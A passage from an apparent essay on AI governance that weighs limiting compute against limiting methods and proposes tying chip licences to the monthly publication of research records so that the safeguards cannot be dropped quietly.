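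Davidson proposes starting by limiting chips and letting methods improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. But better methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. They may also produce models whose reasoning people can't read, while a larger model built with older methods might still reason in plain language. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he has the impression that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

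A reader of the critic's essay raised a problem that applies to all of these remedies. The reader argued that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version without the safeguards, and that the governments in charge would prefer that version. Alexander similarly concedes that a government could adopt Plan A's ban on new openly released models but skip its duty to publish research.

Drafters could make chip licensing harder to separate from the publication of research records. For example, each chip's licence could lapse unless its owner had published that month's records, and a group of smaller countries could hold one of the keys needed to renew it. The American and Chinese governments could still agree to drop the arrangement, but they would have to do so openly, and to replace or reprogram a great many chips while the licences were running out.
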